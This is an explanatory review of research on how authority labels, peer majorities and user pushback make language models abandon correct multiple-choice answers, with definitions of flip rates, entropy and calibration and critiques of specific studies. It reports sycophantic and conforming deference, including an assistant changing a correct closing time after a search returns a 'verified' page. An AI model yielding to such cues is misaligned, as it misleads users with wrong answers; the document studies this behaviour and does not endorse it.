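# Authority labels, answer changes and confidence in large language models

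## What authority labels and confidence are

An authority label is a phrase in a prompt that credits an answer to someone of rank, expertise or verified standing, such as "team leader", "a subject expert" or "the verified source". A prompt is the text given to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models often move their answers towards the option that the labelled source favours, whether that option is right or wrong. Outside experiments, such labels can appear when software has several models exchange answers under assigned roles, or when a web search returns a page that presents its contents as verified. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) describes an assistant that states a museum's closing time correctly and then changes it because a search has returned a page with a different, "verified" time.

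Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer separately from the answer itself. They can ask the model for a number for how sure it is, or compute a figure from the probabilities behind its output. Many studies of authority labels use multiple-choice questions, which make answer changes easy to count and the probabilities easy to read.

### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

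A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of option i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

so that higher scores get larger shares and the shares add up to one. For a question with four options, researchers can take just the scores of the letters A, B, C and D, apply softmax to those four values and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses this method.

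Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra and D. Perth, and its scores are 2.48 for C, 1.61 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for D. (These and all later figures for this question are invented.) Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 60% for C, 25% for A, 10% for B and 5% for D. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, so it answers C every time. If it instead draws the token at random according to these probabilities, it answers A about one time in four, even with no outside influence.

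The first letter of a reply is not always its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which opens with the token A but names C. Some probability also goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as spaces or the opening words of an explanation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore computes one figure that includes this probability and another that counts only the letters. If a quarter of the probability in the Australian example went to other tokens, C would have 45% on the first count and 60% on the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also gives evidence that models select an option before the point of answering and attach its letter later, so a letter's probability reflects both steps.

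### Claims, speakers and labels

The model's answer to the question alone, with no endorsement in the prompt, is the neutral baseline. An experimenter can then add a line after the question in several forms:

| Form | Line added |
|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | (none) |
| Bare claim | The answer is A. |
| Claim with a speaker | Jack thinks the answer is A. |
| Claim with an authority label | Jack (team leader) thinks the answer is A. |

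The label in the last row follows the format in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which puts a role in brackets after a simulated colleague's name. The endorsed option in all three added lines is A, Sydney, which is wrong here, but an endorsed option can also be right.

A flip is a change from the baseline answer to the endorsed option. If the endorsed option is A, a model that moves from C to A has flipped. A model that moves from C to B has not, nor has one that chose A from the start. Accounting for the baseline answer makes a large difference to the count. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the endorsed wrong option in 21.4% of its valid answers, but for 10.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without an endorsement.

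The label effect is narrower still. It is the extra movement to the endorsed option when an experimenter adds a label to an otherwise identical claim. In the table, it is the difference between the last two rows. Comparing the last row with the baseline would also include the effects of adding a line, a claim and a speaker. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separated some of these effects. They had models answer a yes-or-no question and then reconsider it with no opponent, after "another assistant" had disagreed, or after an assistant "specialized in the domain" had disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the opponent was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist. The label accounts for the difference of 6.9 percentage points, which is less than half of the movement in the specialist condition.

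*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) compares the same candidate answer under different named sources and with no disclosed source, though even an anonymous assistant is a speaker of some kind. This comparison separates the effect of naming any source from the effect of naming one source rather than another.

It is hard to write prompts that differ only in their authority label. Ravikiran and Vohra's prompts include "A subject expert chose option X" and "A student guessed option X". Because "guessed" already suggests doubt, they do not attribute the whole difference in the prompts' effects to the source. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) used the same sentence each time, saying that someone "thinks the answer is" a given letter, and changed only who that person was. For medical questions, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified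 physician.

### Authority bias, sycophancy and conformity

Authority bias is the tendency to favour an answer because the prompt attributes it to an authoritative source. Sycophancy and conformity involve other sources of influence. Sycophancy, as *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) defines it, is a model's tendency to conform to its user's stated opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. Conformity is the tendency to move towards a group's answer. For example, a model might choose Sydney because the user wrote "I think it's Sydney" (sycophancy), because six colleagues all chose it (conformity), or because a "verified source" gave it (authority bias).

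These categories overlap in practice, because a user can claim to be an expert and a member of a group can hold a title. Qu, Fu and Hu's prompts contain six colleagues, some with labels, so the experimenters have to vary group pressure and authority separately. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses "sycophancy" more broadly, to cover agreement with any person or source, and calls authority bias "a type of sycophancy".

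Kumar and Chopra tested whether models themselves make this distinction. They gave models the same wrong answer in two ways, once "according to the verified source" and once from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". They recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, and computed the average difference that each cue made. They then subtracted either the resulting "source direction" or the "user direction" while the model was answering. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with the wrong user by only 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. Two other models showed the same pattern. In a fourth, OLMo-2, a control intervention on the model's general assistant persona reduced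 agreement with the source about as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model.

This is fairly good evidence that a model's deference to a source can differ from its deference to a user. It is weaker evidence about authority itself, because the prompts compare an outside source labeled as verified with a user who also claims expertise.

Sycophancy may not be a single tendency. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without one line of pushback from the user. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, and others only challenged the model's answer. Across ten models, the ranking by susceptibility to assertions was almost unrelated to the ranking by susceptibility to challenges (average correlation −0.01). How a model responds to one kind of user pressure is therefore a poor guide to how it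 responds to another, and there is even less reason to infer its response to authority labels from either.

### Informational and normative influence

Much of the vocabulary in the model studies comes from research on people. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". The two usually occur together but can occur separately, and Deutsch and Gerard point out that people can say things they disbelieve in order to agree with others.

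Their experiment used Solomon Asch's task, in which students matched the length of a line to one of three others after hearing the rest of the group's choices. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials the others unanimously gave a wrong one. In one version, the students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Over two series of 18 trials, they averaged 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers. Other students had the same setup but were also told that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 such errors. Because the false answers were the same in both versions, Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence.

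Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six language models for both kinds of influence. Each model voted on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple, a question with no correct answer. The prompt assigned the model a preference and said that its colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Five followed more often when the prompt added that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. The first result looks normative and the second informational. The first shows that some models respond to descriptions of social exposure, but a model has no standing in the office to lose, and it may just be reproducing how people behave in texts about named ballots.

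*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) examined cases where a model's private information and the public information exactly cancelled out. In a legal task with high uncertainty, models followed their private information in less than half of these cases. Normative influence would produce this pattern, though the study treats it as preliminary.

Terms that do not presuppose human motives are useful for describing language models. Evidential updating means changing an answer because the model treats the source's endorsement as evidence that the option is correct. Compliance means giving the endorsed answer without treating it as more likely to be correct. Evidential updating corresponds closely to informational influence, but compliance is broader than normative influence because it includes cases where a model has merely learned to repeat whatever an authority in the prompt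 has chosen.

Qu, Fu and Hu cite Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) as a foundation for their role labels. In that study, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter's orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level on the machine. The parallel is loose, because the team leader in Qu, Fu and Hu's prompts states an answer but gives no orders.

### Measures of confidence

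Stated confidence is the number or words a model gives when a prompt asks how sure it is. Qu and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 means random guessing, 5 means an answer that "could easily be wrong" and 10 means virtual certainty. A model might answer C to the Australian question with a stated confidence of 8, which it generates as text like the rest of its reply.

Other measures use the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The endorsed-option probability is the probability of the answer the source favours, which in the example is 25%, for Sydney. The top-option probability is the probability of the option the model chooses, which is 60%, for Canberra. If the model switches its answer to Sydney, both measures give the probability of Sydney.

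Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are over all the options:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the entropy is 1.49 bits. Four equally likely options would give the maximum of 2 bits, while 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others would give 0.24 bits. Lower entropy means more concentrated probabilities, and Mammen and colleagues interpret it as higher confidence. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) divides entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one to get a score that rises with confidence. That study averages entropy over all the tokens of an answer, but the same conversion gives about 0.25 for the first example.

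Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) defines it as the requirement that answers with confidence p be correct with probability p. For example, about 70 of 100 answers given at 70% confidence should be right. If only 55 are, the model is overconfident by 15 points at that level. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Because calibration describes a set of answers, nobody can check it on a single answer change.

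A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a simple example. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its reports are useless for picking out mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

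A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the other way round (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held models' answers fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A comparison of confidence with and without a label therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

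An expert's endorsement can be real evidence, and *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer after hearing an opinion may be updating rationally. One would expect such a model to become more confident too, but a model that only complies could change its answer without becoming more certain. Qu and colleagues found that stated confidence doesn't necessarily rise when models follow a label.

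## The study that found answers following labels without rising confidence

Qu and colleagues mainly wanted to compare how often peer answers lead a model away from correct answers and away from wrong ones. Authority labels were a second factor in their experiments, and stated confidence was a side measurement. Their finding about labels and confidence therefore comes from experiments designed largely for another purpose.

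### Two rounds and six simulated peers

In the first round, the model answers a multiple-choice question alone and gives its confidence from 1 to 10. In the second, it sees one line from each of six named peers and answers the question again. The prompt explicitly allows the model to keep or change its answer, and the first question and reply stay in the conversation. The experimenters draw the peers' names from a pool of 40 and their wording from a few set phrases, such as "I am leaning toward (D)". No peer gives a reason. A labelled peer has one of five roles: team leader, research director, senior expert, department head or principal investigator.

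The four models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and at 7 to 9 billion parameters they are very small by current standards. They answered 2,500 questions, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and 250 each from four reasoning tasks on geometric shapes, logical deduction, the timing of events and the tracking of swapped objects. Qu and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds and pooled the results.

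Qu and colleagues compare each final answer with the first-round answer. They call a change from correct to wrong a "harmful revision" and calculate its rate as a share of the initially correct answers. They call a change from wrong to correct a "beneficial revision" and calculate its rate as a share of the initially wrong answers.

The first experiment used three arrangements of peers. In the mixed arrangement, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. For the Australian question, three peers would say Canberra and the others would say Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. In the two unanimous arrangements, all six peers gave the correct answer or all six gave the same wrong answer, which the experimenters picked at random. Each arrangement appeared once with no labels and once with a label on one peer. Qu and colleagues used the mixed arrangement as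 the shared baseline for measuring how much unanimous peers raised each kind of revision.

### One label among six peers

With mixed peers, adding one label raised correct-to-wrong changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered wrong-to-correct changes from 32.7% to 30.4%. The models differed widely. Each cell below gives the percentage without a label, then with one.

| Change and peers | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | All four |
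|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct to wrong, mixed peers | 4.1 → 6.8 | 51.7 → 55.6 | 10.5 → 16.2 | 17.8 → 25.3 | 15.6 → 20.6 |
| Correct to wrong, unanimous wrong peers | 95.5 → 96.8 | 61.3 → 64.0 | 18.4 → 18.4 | 79.6 → 85.2 | 62.9 → 65.0 |
| Wrong to correct, mixed peers | 55.6 → 47.6 | 24.4 → 23.3 | 3.2 → 3.2 | 44.0 → 43.6 | 32.7 → 30.4 |
| Wrong to correct, unanimous correct peers | 98.2 → 99.2 | 39.9 → 39.0 | 5.0 → 4.9 | 59.0 → 67.7 | 51.5 → 54.0 |

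Correct-to-wrong changes rose under mixed peers in all four models and all seven question sets, where the increase ranged from 1.9 to 6.9 points. The fall in wrong-to-correct changes was less consistent. It came almost entirely from Qwen, while the other three models moved by about a point or less. Statistical significance adds little here because the analysis covers on the order of 100,000 rows, enough that Qu and colleagues call significance "essentially guaranteed".

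The mixed result is hard to interpret as a label effect because the paper's text does not specify which of the six peers carries the label. Jack (team leader) might be one of the three who say Canberra or the one who says Sydney. If the label had always been on a correct peer, harmful changes should have decreased, but they increased, so wrong peers presumably carried it at least some of the time. If the experimenters assigned it at random, it was on a correct peer in half of the prompts, and the five-point rise is the net effect of labelling correct peers in some prompts and wrong peers in others. The harmful revision rate also counts a change to any wrong answer, whether or not the labelled peer gave it. Under mixed peers, 16.3% of harmful changes were to an option that no peer had chosen.

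The unanimous arrangements avoid this problem because the labelled peer must back the same answer as everyone else, and the vote stays at six to none with or without the label. In these arrangements, one label raised harmful changes by 2.1 points and beneficial changes by 2.5. Most of the increase came from Llama. Qwen was already following the group more than 95% of the time, so a label could hardly raise that rate.

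In a later experiment on the same question pool, Hu and Qu (2026), *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, also found that a short tag does little by itself. They showed each of six models six lines asserting the same wrong answer. On questions where the model had initially given its answer a probability below 90%, crediting the lines to "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on raised the harmful revision rate by 1.9 points over lines that named no speaker. Introducing the experts as a panel of professors raised it by another 8.8 points.

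### The larger effect of unanimous peers

Replacing the mixed peers with six who agreed on a wrong answer raised correct-to-wrong changes by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, compared with a 5.0-point increase from one label. Models that were already wrong switched to the group's wrong answer in 56.8% of cases. Six correct peers raised wrong-to-correct changes by much less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They describe the harmful effect as five times larger, based on odds ratios (28.5 and 5.2), but in percentage points it is 2.5 times larger. The comparison is also uneven. In the mixed arrangement, the correct answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, so making the peers unanimous adds five votes to a wrong answer but only three to the correct one. Qwen followed unanimous peers about equally in both directions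 (95.5% and 98.2%), but the other three models were more easily misled than corrected. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and that a bare answer from a peer may not help much with them.

A different counting method gave the opposite result for another model. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions and then see each other's answers. They counted a copy that started with a wrong answer only if at least one peer had the right one, and they adjusted for how many peers supported the copy's own answer. With this method, copies that started wrong switched to a peer's correct answer 33.1% of the time, while copies that started right switched to a peer's wrong answer about 24.4% of the time.

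The size of the unanimity effect also depends on how the prompt presents the group. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested the same four models with a short count of how many peers chose each option. A unanimous wrong panel produced about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one, compared with four times as many in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

Some answers change just because the model has to answer twice. In another of Qu and colleagues' experiments, the models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure, compared with 33.9% when the peers were mixed and unlabelled. Llama changed more answers when every peer was unsure (44.0%) than when the peers were mixed (39.5%). Gemma's results also suggest this instability. When all six peers gave the correct answer, it changed 30.6% of all its answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones, so more than four in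 five of its changes went to an answer that no peer had given.

Qu and colleagues did not include a second round without peers. Hu and Qu did, and 10.3% of initially correct answers became wrong when the prompt only asked the model to double-check. Six neutral reminders to review the question raised this to 19.7%, more than the 15.6% that Qu and colleagues found with mixed peers, though the two studies used different sets of models and read the answers differently. In Hao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without seeing any peers, on questions where its copies had disagreed. Re-asking cannot explain the difference between prompts with and without a label, because both ask the question twice.

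### One to five labels

Qu and colleagues tested whether more labels have more influence by putting labelled and unlabelled peers on opposite sides. One to five of the six peers were labelled with a role and backed the same answer, and the rest had no role and backed the opposing one. The labelled side was correct in half of the prompts.

Qu and colleagues measured authority-aligned revision, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the labelled peers endorsed. As the number of labelled peers went from one to five, this share rose by about 30 percentage points when the peers were correct and about 28 when they were wrong. Each extra peer added less than the one before. Because the two increases were similar, Qu and colleagues conclude that labels make models more likely to switch to the endorsed option "regardless of" whether it is correct.

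But the number of votes changed along with the number of labels. The endorsed answer had one vote against five when one peer was labelled, and five against one when five were. A model that ignored the titles and followed the majority would also have moved towards the labelled side as the labels increased. The paper's regressions include the number of labelled peers but no separate term for votes, so they don't show how much of the 28 to 30 points comes from the titles.

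Votes alone could plausibly produce a rise of that size. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, varied the number of unlabelled peers who called a harmless text unsafe. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Qu and colleagues' study, went along with one such peer 29% of the time and with five 72% of the time, a rise of 43 points. Unlike the label experiment, this task had only two possible answers and no peers defending the correct one, so the figure does not directly estimate the vote effect in that experiment.

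The cleanest comparison in the label experiment is three labelled peers against three ordinary ones. The votes are tied, so a model that only counted them would have no reason to prefer the labelled side. The experiment includes two versions of this tie, one with the labels on the correct answer and one with them on the wrong answer. If models chose the correct answer more often in the first version, the labels would be responsible, because nothing else about the vote differs. Qu and colleagues plot the revision rates for both versions but do not give the numbers or make this comparison.

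Their experiment with unsure peers includes an unlabelled tie, in which three peers back the correct answer and three back wrong ones. Models changed their answer in 34.9% of those cases. This figure is an imperfect comparison for the labelled tie because it includes changes to any answer, while authority-aligned revision includes only changes to the endorsed one. The paper also does not report whether the three wrong peers agree with each other.

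In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied labels and votes independently. They told four models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When nine sources gave a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, models followed it 36.5% of the time if the sources were labelled as experts and 16.0% if they were labelled as other language models. Larger groups were also more persuasive. A label can therefore have a substantial effect when the number of votes stays the same, at least when everyone in the group is an expert. However, we can't tell from this how much of the 28 to 30 points in Qu and colleagues' experiment came from titles and how much came from votes.

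### Changes in stated confidence

Qu and colleagues subtract the first-round confidence score from the second-round score. They call stated confidence an "auxiliary self-report rather than a calibrated probability" and use it as a "secondary check" on the label-count result. They conclude that "confidence does not necessarily increase when models revise toward authority-endorsed answers". They take this to suggest that a label can change a model's answer without making the model more certain.

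The appendix gives average changes for the first experiment, again without a label and then with one:

| Cases and peers | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases, mixed peers | −0.70 → −0.71 | −0.57 → −0.64 | 0.00 → −0.09 | −0.40 → −0.48 | −0.39 → −0.45 |
| Harmful cases, unanimous wrong peers | −0.94 → −0.89 | −0.97 → −1.27 | −0.19 → −0.19 | +0.03 → +0.11 | −0.46 → −0.46 |
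| Beneficial cases, mixed peers | −0.32 → −0.38 | +0.28 → +0.30 | −0.20 → −0.18 | −0.56 → −0.60 | −0.22 → −0.24 |
| Beneficial cases, unanimous correct peers | −0.20 → −0.12 | −1.47 → −1.65 | −0.07 → −0.06 | −0.14 → +0.44 | −0.45 → −0.31 |

Pooled over the four models, confidence fell by less than half a point in every condition, and adding a label changed the size of that fall by at most 0.14. Labels sometimes had a larger effect on individual models. When all the peers were correct, a label turned Llama's small fall into a rise of 0.44. When all the peers were wrong, a label deepened Mistral's fall by 0.30.

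Qu and colleagues also report that models were slightly less confident after following unanimous peers than after changing their answer under mixed peers. For beneficial cases without a label, the pooled average change in confidence was −0.45 with unanimous peers and −0.22 with mixed peers. This difference comes from Mistral alone. In the other three models, confidence fell less with unanimous correct peers than with mixed ones.

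A more serious problem is that these averages may include answers that did not change. The paper describes them as changes "after revising", but the pooled figures fit an average over all initially correct (or initially wrong) answers. The revision rates imply that Qwen and Gemma each supplied about 31% of the initially correct answers, Llama 25% and Mistral 13%. Weighting the models' confidence changes by these shares gives −0.46 for unanimous wrong peers without a label, which matches the printed value. Weighting them by the number of answers each model changed gives −0.57. The other pooled figures also fit the first method better. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but if it is right, Gemma's averages mostly describe answers it kept.

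The evidence for the conclusion is strongest in Qwen. It abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when all the peers were wrong, so its average fall in confidence of 0.94 must come almost entirely from changed answers. Llama abandoned 79.6% in the same condition, and its average confidence barely changed (+0.03). These results are fairly good evidence that models can follow a group without reporting more confidence. However, they concern unanimous groups, and one label made little difference to the results.

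### Confidence and the number of labels

For the label-count experiment, the appendix pools the models and groups the cases by whether the model and the labelled peers were initially right or wrong. The averages include some cases where the model had chosen the labelled peers' answer from the start. The paper gives no separate confidence figure for models that switched to that answer.

When the model was wrong and the labelled peers were correct, average confidence fell by 0.28 between the two rounds with one labelled peer and by 0.25 with five. The drop was almost the same size, although authority-aligned revision was about 30 points higher with five labelled peers. When the model was correct and the labelled peers were wrong, average confidence fell by 0.27 with one labelled peer and by 0.54 with five. It fell in all 20 combinations that the appendix lists.

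It is possible to rearrange the figures for initially correct models so that each row has the same votes:

| Votes for correct and wrong answers | Labels on the correct side | Labels on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| 4 and 2 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| 3 and 3 | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 and 5 | −0.59 | −0.54 |

In the tied row, confidence fell by 0.14 more when the three labelled peers opposed the model's initial answer than when they supported it. The first two rows show a slightly larger difference in the same direction, and the last two show little or none. For initially wrong models, the tied figures are nearly equal, at −0.42 with the labels on the correct side and −0.39 with them on the wrong side. So moving the labels from one side to the other changes stated confidence only slightly, if at all. In the top row, the number of labels also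 changes, from five on the correct side to one on the wrong side.

When all six peers said they were unsure, stated confidence fell by an average of 2.93 points, compared with 0.33 in the unlabelled tie. The models could therefore change their stated confidence substantially in response to the prompt, even though it changed little in the label experiment. A rise as large as this fall may not have been possible, though, because a model that starts at 9 or 10 has almost no room to go up. When an answer changes, the scores before and after also refer to different answers, so the difference between them does not measure how far confidence in the endorsed option has moved.

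### Reasoning prompts

Qu and colleagues tested two common ways of making a model reason before it answers. They reported the main results by peer arrangement and apparently pooled labelled and unlabelled prompts, so these results concern resistance to peers in general, not to titles.

The first method was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to think step by step and write a short rationale. This reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers gave the same wrong answer. It also reduced beneficial changes from 52.7% to 32.5% when all peers gave the correct answer, and models then kept their initial wrong answer in 50.3% of cases, up from 27.4%.

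Qu and colleagues suggest that the rationale from the first round, which stays in the conversation, makes the model more likely to keep its first answer. That would help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the models also reasoned in the first round and may have started with a different set of correct answers.

The second method, reflect-then-revise, added a third round with an instruction to reconsider the whole conversation, including whether the peers should influence the model's decision. The rate of harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers agreed on a wrong answer, and the rate of beneficial changes fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when they agreed on the correct one. Both rates fell by a little over a third.

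Reflection often returned the model to its first-round answer. In the unlabelled prompts, it undid 47.9% of the harmful changes and 29.8% of the beneficial ones. This is some evidence that reflection distinguishes bad changes from good ones, although Qu and colleagues describe it as closer to "a partial reset than a true verifier". The difference was smallest when all the peers were wrong, with 41.1% of harmful changes and 33.4% of beneficial ones undone.

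## How far a label alone moves an answer

Qu, Fu and Hu's experiments often changed the number of labels and the number of votes together. Other experiments avoid this by changing only who makes the claim. In most of them, models adopt a wrong answer more often when it comes from an authority than from an ordinary source. The average difference is usually between 10 and 30 percentage points, but it varies widely between models, and a few studies find almost no difference.

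### Isolating the label

An experimenter who changes the source has to keep the endorsed wrong answer the same, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If an expert backed Sydney and a student backed Perth, a model might follow the expert more often just because Sydney is a more plausible capital of Australia.

The experimenter then counts flips only on questions that the model answered correctly at baseline. Ravikiran and Vohra call the result the neutral-conditioned misleading cue adoption rate, or neutral-conditioned adoption rate for short. For a source s, it is

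rate(s) = Σ_i 1[b_i = y_i and a_i(s) = x_i] / Σ_i 1[b_i = y_i and a_i(s) is valid]

For question i, y_i is the right answer, x_i is the endorsed wrong option, b_i is the model's baseline answer, and a_i(s) is its answer after source s endorses x_i. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. An answer is valid if it contains one readable option letter from the list.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly at baseline. When an expert endorses a wrong option, the model gives valid answers to 490 of those 500 questions and picks the endorsed option in 147, so the rate is 147/490, or 30%. If the same sentence with a different source gives 10%, the label effect is 20 percentage points. On the Australian question, a change from Canberra to Sydney counts in both the numerator and the denominator, a change from Canberra to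 Melbourne counts only in the denominator, and an initial answer of Sydney counts in neither.

This rate measures only harmful changes, and it doesn't distinguish lucky guesses at baseline from secure answers. Models also change some answers for no clear reason, so a low rate may be noise. Experimenters can estimate this noise by asking the question again with an irrelevant line, or with no line at all, and counting how often a right answer changes to the same wrong option.

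### Experts, majorities and reliability figures

Ravikiran and Vohra tested GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They took 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from IndicMMLU-Pro, a similar benchmark in Indian languages. Each model answered each question under 11 prompts, for a total of 220,000 outputs. Seven of the prompts included a line endorsing the same randomly chosen wrong option, just before the instruction to reply with a letter. The models answered without reasoning first.

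The pooled adoption rate for the four models was 41.1% for "A subject expert chose option X" and 12.5% for "Most people who saw this question chose option X". The table gives each model's rate in percent.

| Source in the added line | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| A student | 5.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 34.7 |
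| Most people | 12.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| A subject expert | 37.0 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| A source correct 20% of the time | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| A source correct 50% of the time | 2.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 28.2 |
| A source correct 90% of the time | 20.3 | 58.6 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

The expert label had the most influence in all four models, but its lead over "most people" ranged from 8 points in GPT-5.4 to 57 in Gemma. The other sources had no consistent order across models. Claude almost never followed another AI assistant, while Qwen followed a student who had only "guessed" nearly as often as it followed the expert.

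The expert label also helped when the expert was right. Models chose the correct option in 84.9% of valid answers when the added line attributed it to an expert, and in 73.8% when the line attributed it to most people. With no added line, their accuracy was 49.2%.

The last three rows replace the title with a number, so we can calculate how far a model should move if it takes that number at face value. In the earlier example, the model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 25%. If Sydney is right, a source that is correct 90% of the time names it with probability 0.9. If Canberra is right and the source's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it names Sydney with probability 0.1/3. The first figure is 27 times the second, so the endorsement turns odds of 25 to 60 into about 11 to 1 in favour of Sydney. A source that is correct half the time multiplies the odds by 3, which is just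 enough for the model to switch to Sydney. A source that is correct 20% of the time multiplies them by 0.75, so its endorsement should make Sydney slightly less likely.

A model that used the numbers in this way would flip more often as they rose. Gemma clearly did, but Claude did only at 90%. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the number, and Qwen followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one. In every model, "a subject expert" produced more flips than a source correct 90% of the time, by 7 to 17 points. Either the models treat experts as more than 90% reliable, or the word "expert" influences them in a way that a reliability figure does not.

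### How firm these rates are

Ravikiran and Vohra include an irrelevant line in their prompts ("This question was selected from an evaluation set"), but they do not report how often it moved a right answer to the endorsed option. Their smallest figures, such as Claude's 1.3% for another AI assistant, may therefore be noise. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) gives a rough estimate of this noise. Linzmayer and Elhadad repeatedly asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 the same medical questions with nothing added. After a correct first answer, 5.2% of the later answers were the specific wrong option that the experiment would later endorse. The noise in Ravikiran and Vohra's study is probably lower, because they used greedy decoding and Linzmayer and Elhadad sampled tokens at random. Noise of this size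 could not produce a gap of nearly 30 points between experts and majorities, and it should affect both rates about equally.

The 41.1% figure also depends heavily on the mix of languages, because four fifths of the questions were not in English. Averaged over the four named sources, Claude's adoption rate was 3.8% in English but more than 20% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Gemma's was 9.7% in English and between 20% and 36% in the other languages. GPT-5.4 showed no such pattern. The questions in Indian languages were different and harder, so the gap may have little to do with language. Even so, fewer than 41% of correct English answers would probably flip.

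Adoption rates were higher on harder questions. The average was 6.6% on English questions that the other three models all answered correctly and 27.8% on questions that all three got wrong. A correct baseline answer to a very hard question is more likely to be a lucky guess, which a model is less likely to keep.

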